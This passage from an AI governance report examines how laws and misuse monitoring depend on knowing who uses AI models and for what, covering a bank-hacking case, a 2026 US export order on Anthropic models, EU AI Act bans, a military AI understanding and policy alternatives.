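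CrowdStrike itself claimed less. It had "moderate confidence" that the hacker was a Chinese speaker with a financial motive, and did not attribute the attacks to any known group. It based the language judgement on the Chinese prompts and the use of ARTEX. The prompts are much stronger evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX. The hacker had asked about marketplaces for stolen Korean data, but Bot Mutiny also reports that the records showed no specific plan to make money. Investigators could therefore only make an informed guess about the purpose, even with the hacker's own files.

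CrowdStrike might have learned just as much if the model had been running on the hacker's own hardware, because the evidence came from session histories on servers the hacker controlled, and a local model can leave the same files. Finding such files depends on locating the right server and on the hacker being careless. If a more careful hacker had used a local model, investigators would have had no reseller to question and no folders to read, and the only evidence would have been traces of the break-ins on the banks' systems. Banks can look for those traces without knowing which model an attacker used. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that poor security let the hacker in.

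After the attacks, ARTEX's developer took the code offline and said there would be no more public versions. That may slow newcomers, but it doesn't affect copies people had already downloaded. In August, Axios reported another case, in which researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### Which methods still work

Methods that depend on a company receiving the request fail when people run a model at home. Methods that examine the model's output or an agent's actions on a website are less affected because they don't rely on the company's records. Surveys may identify the model more reliably, because someone who has installed a model at home knows which one it is, while users of a company's app may not.

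| Method | Developer-hosted | Third-party-hosted | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Working: the developer receives each request | Partial: the host has the records, but the developer doesn't, and users can switch hosts | Lost: no outside company receives the requests |
| Identity checks | Partial: resellers and shared accounts get around them | Partial: each host sets its own rules | Lost: nobody needs an account to run the model |
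| Network traces | Partial: they show the service, but at best hint at the topic | Partial: they may show the host, but not reliably the model or topic | Lost: prompts never cross the internet, although an agent's web visits do |
| Website traces | Partial: some agents identify themselves, and behaviour can expose others | Partial: behaviour remains, but identification depends on the agent software | Partial: behaviour remains, but a modified model is hard to name |
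| Computing-power accounts | Partial: they reveal large services, not individual users | Partial: they reveal large hosts, not their customers | Lost for home users: there is no rental record |
| Watermarks | Partial: the developer must add one, and editing can remove it | Partial: the host can leave out any mark that is not in the weights | Partial: only a mark in the weights can remain, and fine-tuning can weaken it |
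| AI-text detectors | Partial: they need published text and miss some edited writing | Partial: the same limits apply, and hosts offer many unfamiliar models | Partial: the same limits apply, and users can change the model's style |
| Surveys | Working for broad trends: people can report ordinary use | Partial: users may not know which model or host an app relies on | Working for broad trends: users know what they installed, though some will not admit it |

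*On rented machines, the results are close to those for local use, except that the cloud company has a customer account, a bill and a record of the hardware.*

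## What can laws and misuse monitoring achieve if they depend on knowing about use?

Usage-based governance means rules that depend on who uses an AI system or what they use it for. Officials can enforce such a rule only if someone can establish the relevant fact. Depending on the rule, a provider, an employer or a victim may be able to do so.

### What someone has to find out

| Type of rule | The fact someone must establish | Who could supply it | How good the evidence usually is |
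|---|---|---|---|
| Access: only some people may use a model | The user's nationality, employer or owner | The provider or host, through identity checks | Close to proof for a few vetted customers; otherwise a lead |
| Purpose: nobody may use AI for a certain end | What the user did with the result, and why | The organisation using the AI, its staff or the people affected; sometimes the provider | A lead, until an inspector examines the system or a witness comes forward |
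| Reporting: a company must tell the government about certain events | That the event happened | The company itself; sometimes a victim | Good for what the company reports, but no guide to what it missed |

Access rules are the hardest for a provider to follow because it has to classify every user before answering them, whereas an inspector can investigate a banned purpose afterwards. Suppose a service has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and its nationality check is right 99% of the time. It would let in 500,000 foreign users and lock out 500,000 citizens. A company might accept that error rate for a student discount, but not if each foreign user it let in could put it in breach of the law.

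Reporting duties are easier to comply with, but a company can report only what it notices. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The developer of an open-weight model may learn of an incident only from the news. A provider that looks less hard for misuse will have less to report, so a regulator who wants useful reports also needs to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

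### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the term includes organisations incorporated outside the United States. News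 Times (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown.

Fortune's report from that night, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), says Anthropic argued that the scope of the order left it no choice. Anthropic explained more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) both accept this explanation, but neither author had access to Anthropic's account records.

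The explanation is credible because, as ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, points out, blocking places is simpler than blocking nationalities. Anthropic could have refused connections from abroad that same evening, but a French engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa would still have got through. An identity document would not always have shown who was entitled to access either. A US driving licence does not show citizenship, and a permanent resident with an Indian passport was entitled to keep access.

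Business customers made it harder still. Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that foreign employees may reach a model indirectly, through internal tools or agents that automatically send it requests. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its business customers' staff, and perhaps of those businesses' own customers.

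The difficulty of identifying users explains the withdrawal of Fable 5 better than that of Mythos 5. Anthropic could have asked each Mythos partner which employees were foreign, although it probably could not have done so on a Friday evening. On 26 June the department made this unnecessary. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, and Mayer Brown adds that the letter also covered their foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic then needed to know only whether someone worked for a listed organisation, which the employer could confirm.

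The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic therefore never had to sort Fable's users by nationality, and the episode doesn't show whether it could have done so with more time.

The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, so the identification problem doesn't explain why it acted either. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. If so, a complete shutdown was close to what officials had originally wanted. Anthropic says the technique revealed only minor software flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked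 to concerns about Chinese access* reports those concerns as another possible motive, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about Fable.

Whichever account is right, nationality was a poor guide to whether someone would use the model to attack computers, which was what mattered. The order would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a Canadian defending a hospital's computers.

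The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Fable users receive answers to their prompts but never the model's weights, and for years the government had treated remote access to software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Even if the court rules that the government may restrict access by nationality, providers would still need a way to check users' nationality.

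### Banning a purpose

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a manager uploads recordings of staff meetings to a general-purpose model and asks who sounds resentful. A film editor might upload recordings of actors and ask the same question to choose the best take. The provider receives similar files and prompts, but only the manager's request is likely to break the law. To tell the two requests apart, the provider would have to know that the voices belonged to employees and that the manager was assessing them.

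Other people are better placed to find out. A company that sells emotion-detection software to call centres has to advertise it, the call centre has a contract, and employees may notice that it is scoring their tone of voice. Any of these could give a regulator a lead, which an inspection could turn into proof. The ban is therefore reasonably enforceable against openly sold products, but much less so against a manager quietly using a chatbot, especially one running on the manager's own computer.

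The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, and it makes this ban easier to check by requiring records. Police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and must notify regulators of each use. An auditor can compare the cameras' logs with the approvals. But this works only for systems the auditor knows about, and the Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

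### Human control of military AI

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

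It goes further than a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. It also comes after the United States and China refused in February 2026 to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other nations supported, as RealClearWire (2026) reports.

An outsider checking compliance would first have to decide what "involved" means, because a human can be involved with very different amounts of control. An officer might study each target for an hour, or approve a hundred in ten minutes because the software recommended them. A general might approve a set of rules in the morning and let the software choose targets all day.

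Outsiders would also lack access to the evidence. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a person or a program selected a target. Military systems can run on classified networks with no outside provider, and their operators do not publish their orders. Even an inspection's findings could soon be out of date, because a software update could remove the approval step the next day. Leaks, intercepted messages or an accident investigation might reveal a violation, but none of these offers routine verification.

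The understanding could still help. Both governments have their own reasons not to let software start a war, and a public commitment gives officers and diplomats something to cite when they object to a risky system. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, has argued for working-level talks between experts on AI in nuclear operations, which could at least define the terms. But nobody outside the two armed forces has an evident way to check whether either is keeping the promise.

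### Does monitoring drive offenders to open models?

Providers can act on evidence too weak for a court, so misuse monitoring may achieve more than a legal ban. People disagree about whether the benefits justify the burden on everyone else.

Supporters of monitoring point out that the strongest models appear first on hosted services. These models are only a few months ahead of open-weight ones, but a provider can use that time to stop attackers and warn their victims. Many offenders are also careless, or prefer a better model to one they can run privately. The Russian influence operators in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT to write about wages and dismissals. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard used Claude, although a group with state backing could presumably have run an open-weight model instead.

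Critics reply that providers can describe only the offenders who stayed, and that more determined ones may have moved to open models, leaving honest customers under surveillance. Monitoring does burden customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. After the June order, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Identity checks would add the privacy risks of storing images of passports and faces.

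The evidence that monitoring drives offenders to other models is weak. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of OpenRouter's token traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with roughly 61% of usage among the top models. This shows that many customers switched, but not why. The models also became cheaper and better over this period, and most OpenRouter customers are not criminals. Those who switched still use hosted models, so they have not escaped observation altogether.

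Individual cases are no more conclusive. The hacker who attacked South Korean banks used both open-weight and closed models, and nobody has shown that a ban or refusal influenced the choice. The Chinese labs that Anthropic accused of distillation responded to bans by opening new accounts. They wanted Claude's own answers, so an open-weight model was no substitute. Following offenders after a ban would give better evidence, but a provider loses track of them once it bans them.

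Monitoring may be worthwhile even if many criminals switch models to avoid it. Suppose 100 criminals use a hosted model, and monitoring makes 30 of them switch to a local one. If the provider catches 40% of the other 70, it stops 28 criminals. But if the 30 who left were going to cause 80% of the harm, the provider prevents only 8% of it. The provider wouldn't have caught those 30 without monitoring either, but their new model may answer requests that the old one would have refused.

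Monitoring is therefore easiest to justify for newly released abilities that open models don't yet have, and for widespread misuse by people who take few precautions. Collecting more data on everyone to try to catch a few skilled attackers who have good alternatives is harder to justify.

### Sharing signs of misuse

Companies could make better use of the data they already have by sharing indicators of misuse, such as internet addresses, payment details, malicious files and descriptions of suspicious prompts. This would help when someone splits a task between services or moves from one host to another after a ban. Anthropic shared indicators with other companies after the distillation campaigns. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns and to let officials see its threat reports before publishing them.

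The main drawback of sharing information about flagged customers is that mistakes spread. If one provider wrongly flags 50 customers and four others copy its list, each of those customers could lose five services. The five bans would look like strong evidence, although they all rest on one company's judgement. Sharing also gives competitors information about each other's customers. Companies can limit both problems by sharing technical traces rather than conversations, and by checking their own records before they ban anyone.

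### Measures that need less knowledge of use

Governments can also try to reduce harm without finding out who is using AI for what.

| Measure | What someone still has to know about use | Does it cover models people run themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Nothing | Yes, if the tests take place before the developer publishes the weights |
| Staged access | Which organisations have access, and whether they keep others out | No, and it loses its effect once an open-weight model catches up |
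| Duties on hosting companies | Who the customers are, and sometimes what they ask for | No |
| Checks on DNA orders | Nothing about AI, only who is ordering which DNA | Yes |
| Liability for harm | Who used which system in one particular case | Only if evidence of the use survives |
| Stronger defences | Nothing | Yes |

Tests before release can show what a model can do without requiring anyone to know who will use it. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the order creates no licensing requirement or government veto. The main drawback is delay, and testers can still miss things. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards, yet officials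 learned of the Amazon bypass within three days of Fable's release. For open-weight models, testers also need to measure what the model can do once users remove its safeguards.

Voluntary testing can also become compulsory in practice. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies know about the "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process (S&P Global, 2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its testing framework in early August without publishing it. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves outsiders unsure even which models the framework covers.

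Under staged access, a developer first releases a model to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and Stratfor reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations vetted by the US government. A developer can check a hundred organisations far more thoroughly than a hundred million people. But somebody has to choose the organisations, and a small hospital or a foreign ally may have to wait for tools that would help it find its security flaws. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use AI are moving from open politics into national security.

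Duties on hosting companies would affect people who use open-weight models without running them at home. A government could require hosts to check customers, keep records or run misuse classifiers. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration is reportedly considering a much broader order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. The main drawback of strict duties is that legitimate users lose cheap services, while offenders can turn to a foreign host or their own hardware.

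Controlling the weights themselves would be harder. Just Security argues that customer checks on open models would destroy the open access that makes them useful and do little about domestic misuse. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the US government only a narrow legal path to regulating these models.

Some harmful projects have a physical step that is easier to observe than the use of AI. Someone who used a model to design a dangerous virus would probably need to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, whether or not AI was involved. These checks delay some legitimate research and take staff time. Offenders may look for a supplier that does not check, buy a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory, or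 use AI to alter a sequence so that it no longer resembles a listed one. Hacking has no equivalent step, although fraud usually involves a payment that a bank can stop.

Liability lets victims sue a developer, host or user for harm that has already happened. A court only has to investigate one case instead of millions of conversations, and it can order companies to hand over records. But liability does little to deter an offender nobody can identify, such as the hacker in the South Korean case. If developers were liable for everything strangers did with their models, some would stop publishing weights, and hospitals and researchers would lose models they run privately.

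Stronger defences work against an attacker using any model, or none. Banks can repair known flaws, limit what each employee's account can reach and watch for unusual transfers of data. These steps might have stopped the South Korean hacker. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, if misuse classifiers don't block them. But every organisation that an attacker might choose has to put these defences in place, including small businesses and clinics with no security staff.
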